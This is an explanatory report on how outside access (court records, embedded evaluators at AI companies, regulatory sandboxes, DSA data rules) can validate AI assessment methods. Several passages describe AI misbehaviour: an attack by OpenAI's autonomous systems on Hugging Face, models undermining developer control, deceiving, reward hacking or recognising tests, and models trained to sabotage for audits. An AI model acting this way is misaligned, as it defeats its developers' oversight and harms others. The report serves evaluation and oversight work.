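### When the data are not in dispute

Public bodies hold records too, and outsiders can sometimes get them through courts or freedom-of-information laws. In 2021, researchers used data obtained through court orders to audit the software that US immigration authorities use to classify detainees by risk. In the best-known case, the news organisation ProPublica obtained individual COMPAS scores through a public-records request and matched them with later arrests in 2016. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

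ProPublica found that the score wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. This finding is compatible with the vendor's reply that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

Imagine a tool that flags 60% of future reoffenders in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and suppose that 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In a group where 500 people reoffend, it flags 300 of them and 200 others, so it wrongly flags 40% of the people who stay out of trouble. In a group where 250 reoffend, it flags 150 of them and 100 others, which is only 13% of those who do not. In general, if s is the sensitivity, v is the share of flags that are right, and b is the share of the group that reoffends, the false-positive rate is

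f = s × (1 − v)/v × b/(1 − b).

If two groups have the same s and v but different values of b, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false accusations. More records would make the estimate of each rate more precise, but they would not show which rate a court should equalise.

Zaccour and colleagues argue that disputes like this one result largely from poor access and could be avoided with better access. This seems too optimistic. They mention a suggestion that ProPublica's data lacked some of the inputs to COMPAS, which may have distorted ProPublica's results. But ProPublica had the actual scores, and they say themselves that missing inputs do not affect an audit that uses a system's actual outputs. The disagreement about which measure to use would have remained even if ProPublica had obtained the model itself.

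Auditors have since tended to choose a measure that suits the decision at stake. Obermeyer and colleagues audited a healthcare algorithm with the kind of test that COMPAS's vendor favoured, checking whether a score meant the same thing for Black and white patients, and found racial bias. Zaccour and colleagues chose a measure for their own parole model that does not depend on who was later arrested, because historical bias in policing affects arrest records. An arrest reflects what the police did as well as what the person did, so even complete records from real use may not contain the ground truth that an audit needs.

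## Assessors working inside AI companies

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with some of the access its staff have. When a company sends records to outsiders, it decides what to include, but an embedded assessor can ask for material the company would not have thought to send. Embedded assessors also see methods applied to the real systems, which avoids disputes about whether a stand-in model is realistic. But each report covers only one company over a few weeks or months, so it can show that a method missed something, but not how often the method does so.

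### From tests before release to work on site

Outside testers first examined frontier models briefly, just before release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to examine hacking ability, laboratory planning, deception and several other areas.

Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that testing only the final version of a model is not enough. A model can do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors all its uses, and a finished model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face,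 a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo Research was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, but its argument about timing is sound, because a method cannot detect a fault in something it never examines.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed an unredacted risk report for Anthropic in 2025. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes METR's later, wider exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, along with information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

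The companies promised much more in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access", as NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

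On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. In October Anthropic gave a team from METR employee-like access.

### Mistakes that inside access exposed

Several of these early reviews found that a company's own assessment had missed something. In the 2025 review, METR saw Anthropic's drafts with and without redactions and asked follow-up questions in writing and in conversation. Both the risk report and METR's review changed as a result. The questions also helped Anthropic notice an internal miscommunication about how its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. However, METR had to take many other answers on trust, and doubted that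 the process would work against a company trying to manipulate it.

In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal security and monitoring systems and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. These are confirmed, but nobody knows how many others the employee missed.

METR's review of a staff survey is more instructive because it concerned the method itself. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR a non-public supplement to the report. According to METR, the supplement included the survey questions, details of how the company followed up with participants, and an internal review of the report.

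METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was poorly framed and had too few participants and response options. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The argument was also incomplete because it covered AI fully automating research but not AI merely making research much faster.

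METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had therefore reached a conclusion METR considered right by a method that could not support it, and might have reached the same conclusion about a more dangerous model.

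Some of this criticism did not require inside access. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, had also questioned Anthropic's surveys of staff productivity and suggested that a third party run them. The miscounted answer was harder to spot from outside. Not every inside review found serious problems. In March, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by the same model presented its evidence clearly for the most part.

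### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

METR returned to automated research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which addresses whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. If it is, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than a company assumes in its safety tests.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems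 or unreleased models.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Both 1.1 and 1.4 lie outside the confidence interval, so the interval does not cover all the uncertainty about how to analyse the data. METR allowed for this in its overall judgement of "around twice", and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

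METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison understates its progress. Choosing between them requires knowing how well the index measures ability, which assessors cannot learn from access to Anthropic's offices. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica cautions that progress on more complex work may differ.

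METR is more tentative about the cause, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic's progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times its earlier rate instead of 2 times. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration.

The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private report, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private report, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that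 "roughly two" would have been more informative.

A method that produces 1.97 cannot show that the true value is below 2 unless its error is under 2%. Nobody can measure research speed that precisely, and METR's estimates of a closely related quantity ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public version alone would not have shown how close the estimate was to 2.

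### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

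Readers can therefore tell roughly where the gaps are, but they cannot check whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly. This matters more because, as METR acknowledges, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure about it. Brinsa attributes the judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so it was not unanimous. A different team might have reached a different answer from the same material, as the risk analysts did with the ammonia store.

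METR's assessment thus involved conditions close to the real system, but its result is hard for others to check. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a similar point about access in general, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests are also important.

### OpenAI's four agreements

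In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the details that OpenAI and the assessors published.

| Assessor | What it will assess | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, saved versions from training, training data, test results, records of flagged behaviour, and some staff |
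| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the models' internals to find and correct problems | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own tests and monitors may have missed | Saved versions of the model, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected internal tests, transcripts, and safety-case documents |

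METR's and Transluce's assignments are directly relevant to validation because both involve looking for faults in OpenAI's own methods. Goodfire's assignment is closer to helping with OpenAI's work. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research will publish one report on whether training rewards subversion and another on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how any redactions limit its conclusions.

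Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks for its embedded assessment pilot with OpenAI, starting in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI does not pay Transluce but covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. It receives the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control over the rest and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused.

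Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious restriction for an assessment of OpenAI's methods. If the tests worked on released models but failed on a newer internal one, the public report could describe only the success. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management would see the failure, but other researchers could not learn from it.

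OpenAI says these agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thinks this may be true but that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised on 12 September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Still, a six-week pilot is a reasonable way to test whether the arrangement works. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

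### What staff can tell an assessor

Staff often know which tests are unreliable before anyone writes it down. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Von Arx objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read its internal Slack messages.

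Apollo Research may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In response, OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Apollo Research also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo Research may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This rule is sensible because an employee's casual remark may be wrong, and a formal confirmation lets readers hold the company to its statement. But suppose an engineer mentions that a safety test often crashes and records the crash as a pass. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo Research could not reproduce it, readers would learn that some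 information was missing but not that the test was faulty.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, takes OpenAI's latest firings as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. Whatever the reasons for the firings, they may also make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor. An assessor who hears of no problems then can't easily tell whether staff know of none or are afraid to mention them.

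### The argument over conditions

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on 18 September. The signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, want companies to:

- choose evaluators they do not own or govern, with which they have no other significant business, and whose pay does not depend on their findings
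- embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree
- allow evaluators to publish their methods, findings and evidence, subject only to brief and narrow redactions, and to talk directly to the company's board
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding
- give evaluators the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

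Some signatories work for evaluators that would benefit from these terms, including Transluce, METR and SecureBio. They also have direct experience of what limits their work. OpenAI's agreements meet some of the letter's conditions, notably by using several organisations and giving Transluce a route to the board committee. However, they provide much less access than the conditions require, and they ban publishing results about internal models, which goes beyond the redactions the letter would permit.

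The letter gives the AEF-1 standard as an example of how to codify such terms. METR, SecureBio and Transluce adopted it early, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Reporting conditions in a standard way helps readers compare reports and see where a company restricted the work. The standard covers how freely assessors work but not how accurate they are, so an assessor could meet every condition and still use a method that misses most faults.

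Anthropic justifies company control by citing the same security and commercial concerns that limit outside access in general. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), the companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to a rival. The proposed safeguards included having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

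Brundage and colleagues accept that some information should remain confidential, but point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. Evaluators can take precautions too, as METR (2026) does by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and limiting who can see the most sensitive material. Such precautions work well against leaks during an assessment, but they don't solve the problem of publication, since a fact that would help readers judge a model's risk may also help a competitor build its own model.

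The September promises came under the most strain over publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

Two days later, Anthropic announced terms for METR that were less restrictive than this suggested. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the company as saying it cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was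 justified.

METR's November assessment began in August, under terms that allowed redaction of anything non-public. A later report under the October terms would show whether their narrower redaction categories give readers more evidence.

An assessor's independence also depends on who pays and selects it. Anthropic pays Accenture, though Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. METR and Transluce refuse payment, which removes one source of influence, but they still depend on companies for access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 and have not settled its terms, so Transluce may be writing up the first assessment while it negotiates the second.

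OpenAI also chose the four organisations and set out in advance what it wanted tested. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles, and that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay protects users, but it also means the assessor should record the fault as it was first found, because a report that described only the repaired system would hide the original method's failure.

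### From single discoveries to error rates

Embedded assessors have so far listed problems that companies missed, but have not established how many problems there were to find. Without that total, the list cannot be used to calculate a method's sensitivity, which is the share of existing problems it detects. The list is also likely to be a biased sample, because assessors and companies decide together where to look, and a company can prevent publication of some results.

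METR's work at OpenAI could produce an estimate of the share of misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitoring flags, because METR can draw samples from a training run and see what the monitoring flagged. If METR examined a random sample of transcripts and found 50 cases of misbehaviour, of which OpenAI had flagged 30, the monitoring's sensitivity on that run would be about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 74%. This estimate would use METR's judgement as the ground truth, so it would leave out any misbehaviour that both METR and OpenAI missed, and the true sensitivity could be lower.

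Two teams working separately can estimate how much they both missed, using a method that ecologists developed to count fish. If the first team finds n₁ faults, the second finds n₂, and m faults appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

Suppose the first team finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the faults that the first team found, which suggests that it finds about half of all faults, so its 15 imply a total of about 30. Together the teams have found 25, leaving about 5 that neither has found. The number missed is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easier faults.

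This calculation requires two teams that examine the same system for the same kind of fault. OpenAI gave its four assessors mostly different assignments, which broadens the assessment but leaves little overlap to measure. Apollo Research and METR will both look for misbehaviour during training, so a rough comparison may be possible if they study the same run and OpenAI lets them exchange results.

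Companies could also test the assessors. Anthropic has tried its own pre-release audit on models it had trained to sabotage the company, and it could include a similar model, or a safety report with deliberate errors, in the material it gives an embedded team. The team would know that there might be a planted fault, but not where. The company would have to disclose the exercise afterwards and publish what the team missed as well as what it found. But it could then score the assessors against a known answer while they worked in the same offices and with the same tools as in real assessments.

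## Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, rather than hosting embedded assessors largely on its own terms. The regulator can in principle examine a real product, its documents and its use together. Sandboxes exist mainly to help companies bring new products to market and to help regulators write better rules. They can also produce evidence about assessment methods, because companies try out their tests with officials watching who may later have to rely on them.

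### How a sandbox runs

Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with others. Under Article 58, a company that applies should get an answer within three months. The company and the authority then agree on a written plan. The company develops or tests its system under the authority's supervision, sometimes in real conditions, and the authority can stop the tests if it finds a serious risk that cannot be reduced. Afterwards, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons.

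The legal relief is fairly narrow. Authorities will not fine a company for breaking the Act if it follows the plan and their guidance in good faith, but the company remains liable for any damage to other people. Article 59 also lets participants reuse personal data collected for other purposes, under strict conditions, to develop systems that serve an important public interest such as health. This could help with validation because realistic test data is hard to get. Articles 60 and 61 cover tests of high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. An authority has to approve the plan, the tests can normally last up to six months with one extension, and the people involved generally have to give informed consent.

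A company can use its exit report as evidence that it complies with the Act, and the bodies that check compliance must take the report positively into account. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer tests they expect to pass. The exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree. Authorities must publish their annual reports or summaries of them, but these might not include how many faults a particular method missed.

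Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to set up the sandboxes. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Portuguese law firm VdA reports that the deadline is now 2 August 2027, so no member state has to have a sandbox yet. The Act's obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, according to a European Parliament summary. If a country opened its sandbox on the last permitted day and took three months to answer an application, the company would have about one month for testing before those obligations began.

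### The AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has completed two rounds of a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes the first. About 40 organisations applied during two weeks in autumn 2024. The agency shortlisted nine and chose five. One of the five became insolvent, and the other four finished in March 2025. Each signed non-binding terms, worked with a case manager and wrote a test plan with the agency. Some tests used stored or artificial data, and others took place in hospitals, where nobody used the product's output to treat patients.

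Participation in the AI Airlock does not count as regulatory approval. The MHRA did not review participants' technical files or have access to their test data, which it considered appropriate because it wanted to find gaps in the rules rather than judge products. The evidence about assessment methods therefore comes from companies testing their own products. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) describes the reports as only a snapshot of participants' validation work.

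The second round ran from April 2025 to March 2026. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), there were 51 applications and seven participants. Three ran tests, and the other four only took part in workshops.

### A judge, a risk score and a dashboard

In the first round, Philips examined whether one language model could check another's work. Its product drafts the summary at the end of a radiology report. An AI judge scored summaries from 0 to 10 for accuracy, clarity, completeness and groundedness (whether the report supports the summary). Two radiologists agreed with the judge's scores 75% of the time on accuracy, 84% on clarity, 65% on completeness and 78% on groundedness.

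These figures are hard to interpret because the judge tended to give high scores, such as 9. If most of the summaries were good, a judge that gave every summary a 9 would show high agreement without detecting anything. The judge also favoured summaries that contained recommendations, appropriate or not.

Philips had a stronger test available. It planted errors in 20 real and 20 artificial reports, such as swapping left for right or one organ for another, to make 100 faulty versions of each kind. It also made changes that the judge was supposed to ignore. Together, these changes could have been used to measure the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate. The MHRA report describes the design in some detail but gives neither figure.

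The human standard was also uncertain. In a separate exercise, two radiologists compared 20 real reports with artificial versions. Their ratings were significantly correlated on only one question, and that correlation was negative. The report suggests that the sample may have been too small or that the radiologists may have had too little training in using the scales.

AutoMedica ran a better-controlled comparison. Its product, SmartGuideline, answers doctors' questions by retrieving text from official medical guidance. Evaluators found no hallucinations (plausible but false statements) in 436 SmartGuideline answers, compared with 23 in 436 ChatGPT-4o answers. Zero in 436 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.7%. This is useful evidence about the product, but AutoMedica's method of converting the counts into a risk score has a flaw.

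The company multiplied a score for likelihood by a score for severity, taking the highest of each across hallucinations and unanswered questions. ChatGPT got 3 × 3 = 9, a high risk, and SmartGuideline got 2 × 1 = 2, a low risk. SmartGuideline's hallucinations received the lowest severity score because the test had not found any. But the harm a hallucination could do does not depend on whether the test found one. With ChatGPT's severity score, SmartGuideline's total would have been 2 × 3 = 6.

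Another participant, Newton's Tree, tested a dashboard for monitoring AI tools in hospitals. One of its measures is how often staff agree with the AI, because rising agreement may mean they have stopped checking its output. Agreement rose among four readers in Glasgow but stayed fairly stable among four in Leeds. The Glasgow readers were all trainees and often worked at night or early in the morning. Three of the Leeds readers had more than ten years' experience, and all four worked office hours.

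The report's executive summary says that the pilot "identified a pattern of over-reliance" at one hospital. The case study is rightly more cautious, since this was an interim analysis of eight people and one reader could have caused much of the trend. The Glasgow readers might also have agreed with the AI more because they had learned when it was right. To show over-reliance, Newton's Tree would need to measure how often readers accepted incorrect findings.

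### The same safeguards in simulation and in use

The most informative test of external validity came from TORTUS, whose software listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. In the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the company describes testing two safeguards on simulated and real consultations. The Shell removes or rewrites statements that the transcript does not support, and the Context Guardrail blocks improper instructions that a user types into a field meant for extra information.

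TORTUS measured drift, its term for unsupported statements that could influence a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision. For the real consultations, it reran the software in the background without storing patients' data or changing the notes doctors received.

| Safeguards switched on | Simulated notes with drift | Real notes with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
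| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell worked well in both settings. The Context Guardrail reduced drift in simulation, but TORTUS found no significant effect in real use. TORTUS based that finding on the share of each note's text that was affected, which hardly changed. By the measure in the table, the guardrail seems to help when used alone but do slight harm when added to the Shell, so the conclusion depends partly on which measure is used.

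The two settings differed because TORTUS had added to every simulated consultation a prompt designed to change the software's behaviour. Only about 15% of real users typed anything into the box, and they rarely tried to manipulate the software. The real-world result shows that publishing only the simulation would have given a misleading impression of what the guardrail does in ordinary use. With so few attempts at manipulation, it does not show that the guardrail fails against an attack. Few of the methods in earlier sections have had the same test run on both artificial and real cases.

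The drift measure examines only statements that the transcript does not support, the same ones the Shell is designed to remove. If both mistake an unsupported statement for a supported one, neither will catch the error. The measure also relies on an AI judge to decide which unsupported statements count as drift. The MHRA cites the 39% figure as evidence that such software can go beyond its intended purpose, although it concludes from another participant's work that an AI judge is not enough on its own.

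At least one of the published figures must be wrong. With both safeguards on, the reported share of simulated notes containing drift of any kind is 10%, but the share containing drift in the "other" category alone is 12%. The mistake may be minor, but the participants did all the testing and analysis themselves, so readers cannot assume that the regulator checked the numbers.

### Known changes and uncertain answers

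NHS England used the second round to test a monitoring system for a tool that summarises hospital notes. In one scenario, it planned to replace the tool's language model, for example Claude 3.7 with Claude 4.6, and see whether the monitoring detected the change. The team would know when it had swapped the models, so it could check whether the monitoring was correct.

A system may detect the swap even when safety has not declined, since the new model may write better summaries. NHS England concluded that automated measures can detect change but that clinicians need to help calibrate them. The test used artificial notes, so it does not show how well the monitoring would work on real hospital records, which are messier.

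Octopath, which makes software for examining tissue samples, raised a different problem in a workshop. Its software reportedly found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and molecular staining suggested that many of the extra cells were dividing. Suppose the pathologists found 100 cells and the software found those and 32 more. An assessment that treats the pathologists' findings as the ground truth would count 32 of the software's 132 detections (24%) as false alarms, even if all of them were correct, and so penalise the software for outperforming the experts. Octopath presented these figures as an illustration, and the Airlock did not test them.

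### Sandboxes that mainly give advice

Much of what sandboxes produce is guidance. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office runs one for products that use personal data in new ways, and the Financial Conduct Authority works with firms that want to test products on real consumers. Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, publishes reports on its sandbox projects. One concerns a tool that the welfare agency wanted to use to predict how long people would be on sick leave, and deals largely with whether the agency had a legal basis for developing and using it. The report is valuable to other public bodies, but it does not test whether any method of assessing the tool works.

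Spain's pilot sandbox, which began before the AI Act's main obligations applied, led to practical guides on how companies can meet them. Such guides can make assessments more consistent, as the Dutch "coloured books" did for chemical plants, but they do not provide evidence that the assessments find real faults.

Parts of the Airlock belong in the same category. In the first round, OncoFlow, which makes software for planning cancer treatment, surveyed 16 clinicians about explanations of AI recommendations. Three-quarters rated understanding the AI's reasoning as extremely important, but the survey did not test whether the explanations they received were accurate.

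When participants in the second round of workshops discussed in the abstract whether a product was a medical device, they gave weight to disclaimers and the wording of its stated purpose. When they saw concrete examples, they relied much more on what the product did. This suggests that regulators who judge a product from its description may reach a different answer from those who see it in use. The workshops were discussions rather than controlled experiments, so they cannot show how often the answers would differ.

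### Who takes part

Companies volunteer for sandboxes, and regulators choose among the volunteers. The Airlock required applicants to have a product ready for testing and, for tests on data or in hospitals, their own data and test environment. Companies with poor records or something to hide are less likely to apply or to be chosen. A method that works on the participants' products may therefore work less well on an uncooperative company's products. Selection can also make the test of a method harder. The Airlock looked for products that posed a regulatory problem, and existing methods may work less well on these than on ordinary products.

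Only seven participants ran tests over the two rounds, mostly on different questions, which is too little evidence to settle the matter. The closest they came to repeating a trial was that Philips, TORTUS and NHS England all used an AI judge, though for different tasks. Some tests had good comparisons, such as AutoMedica's against ChatGPT, but nobody has compared the faults found in a sandbox with those the usual approval process would have found in the same products.

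Two independent evaluations of the Airlock reported that participants valued the programme, but neither set out to measure whether the assessment methods gave correct results. The University of Nottingham interviewed 25 people involved in the first round. The research agency Woodnewton evaluated the second round and also found that participants wanted the programme to lead to clearer guidance.

Defenders can reply that regulators learn things from sandboxes that a controlled trial might not reveal, such as what a method costs and where it breaks down in practice. AutoMedica postponed part of its work on the consistency of ChatGPT's answers because of the cost. One of Philips's reviewers found a five-point scale hard to use and suggested three points. Technical experts in the second round thought testing needed six to 12 months, but participants had about five. A regulator that plans to require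 a test needs to know these things, even if it can't learn from them how accurate the test is.

Regulators can also reduce secrecy by making publication a condition of entry. The Airlock published detailed case studies in both rounds, including results unfavorable to the participants. Outsiders can find the flaw in AutoMedica's risk score and the impossible percentage in TORTUS's figures only because the reports are public. A strict publication rule might deter some companies, but under the AI Act's default, a company can read its exit report and then keep it private.

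No developer of frontier models took part in either round of the Airlock, although participants often used their models. Philips used Anthropic's Claude, and TORTUS used an OpenAI model as its judge. These participants were customers of the model developers, so their tests could show how a model behaved in one product but not how its developer had trained or assessed it. Participants also warned that changes to another company's model can alter a product in ways hard to trace to a particular update.

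A sandbox like the Airlock is probably of little use to a frontier developer. The Airlock helps companies understand the rules for medical devices, and those rules cover a general-purpose model only if someone intends it for a medical purpose. The AI Act's sandboxes may attract a wider range of companies, but entry will still be voluntary, whereas separate powers in the Act allow regulators to demand access to general-purpose models.

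## Access that the law requires

Sandboxes and embedded assessments both depend on a company agreeing to take part, but a law can require a company to give access. Most access laws give it to regulators, who can compel a company to hand over information but usually have to keep it confidential. A few give it to independent researchers, who can publish what they find. Either kind of access could help validate an assessment method, although lawmakers wrote nearly all of these laws to check products and companies.

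### Article 40, step by step

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take measures to reduce them. To study those risks, researchers can apply to the company for data that are already public on its service (Article 40(12)) or to a regulator for internal data (Article 40(4)). The European Commission set out the procedure for internal data in a delegated act (detailed secondary rules) in July 2025, and it took effect that October.

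1. The researcher applies through an online portal and has to meet seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and be able to protect the data. They must also show that they need the data, use them only to study systemic risks or the measures against them, and publish the results free of charge.
2. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, vets the application. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, researchers can start with the regulator in their own country, but the one where the company is established makes the final decision. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered in September 2025.
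3. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request for the data.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide.
5. The researcher receives the data in the form the request specifies, for instance inside a secure computing environment.

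The delegated act's examples of what researchers can request include the results of tests on new features and data on how a company moderates content. Both could show whether a company's own assessments are right. But a study of an assessment method would qualify only if it also contributed to understanding a systemic risk or a measure against one.

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies exploit this by taking the word to mean aggregated, anonymised datasets that they define in advance. Aggregated data can reveal an error rate but not its cause.

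### Applications, fines and faulty data

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications for internal data by 19 May 2026. Nearly four months later, on 16 September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said in a conference speech that none had yet been approved, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

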